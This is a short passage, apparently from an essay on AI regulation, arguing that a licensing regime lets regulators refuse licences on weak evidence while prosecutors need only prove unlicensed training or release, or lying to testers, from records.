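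Licensing can avoid much of the conflict. A regulator could refuse a licence to an AI on fairly weak evidence that it outperforms people by the stated margin, since a refusal sends nobody to prison and the developer can ask for another test. The crime would be to train or release such a system without a licence, or to lie to the tester. A prosecutor can prove those things beyond reasonable doubt from records, without persuading a jury that the AI outperforms people.
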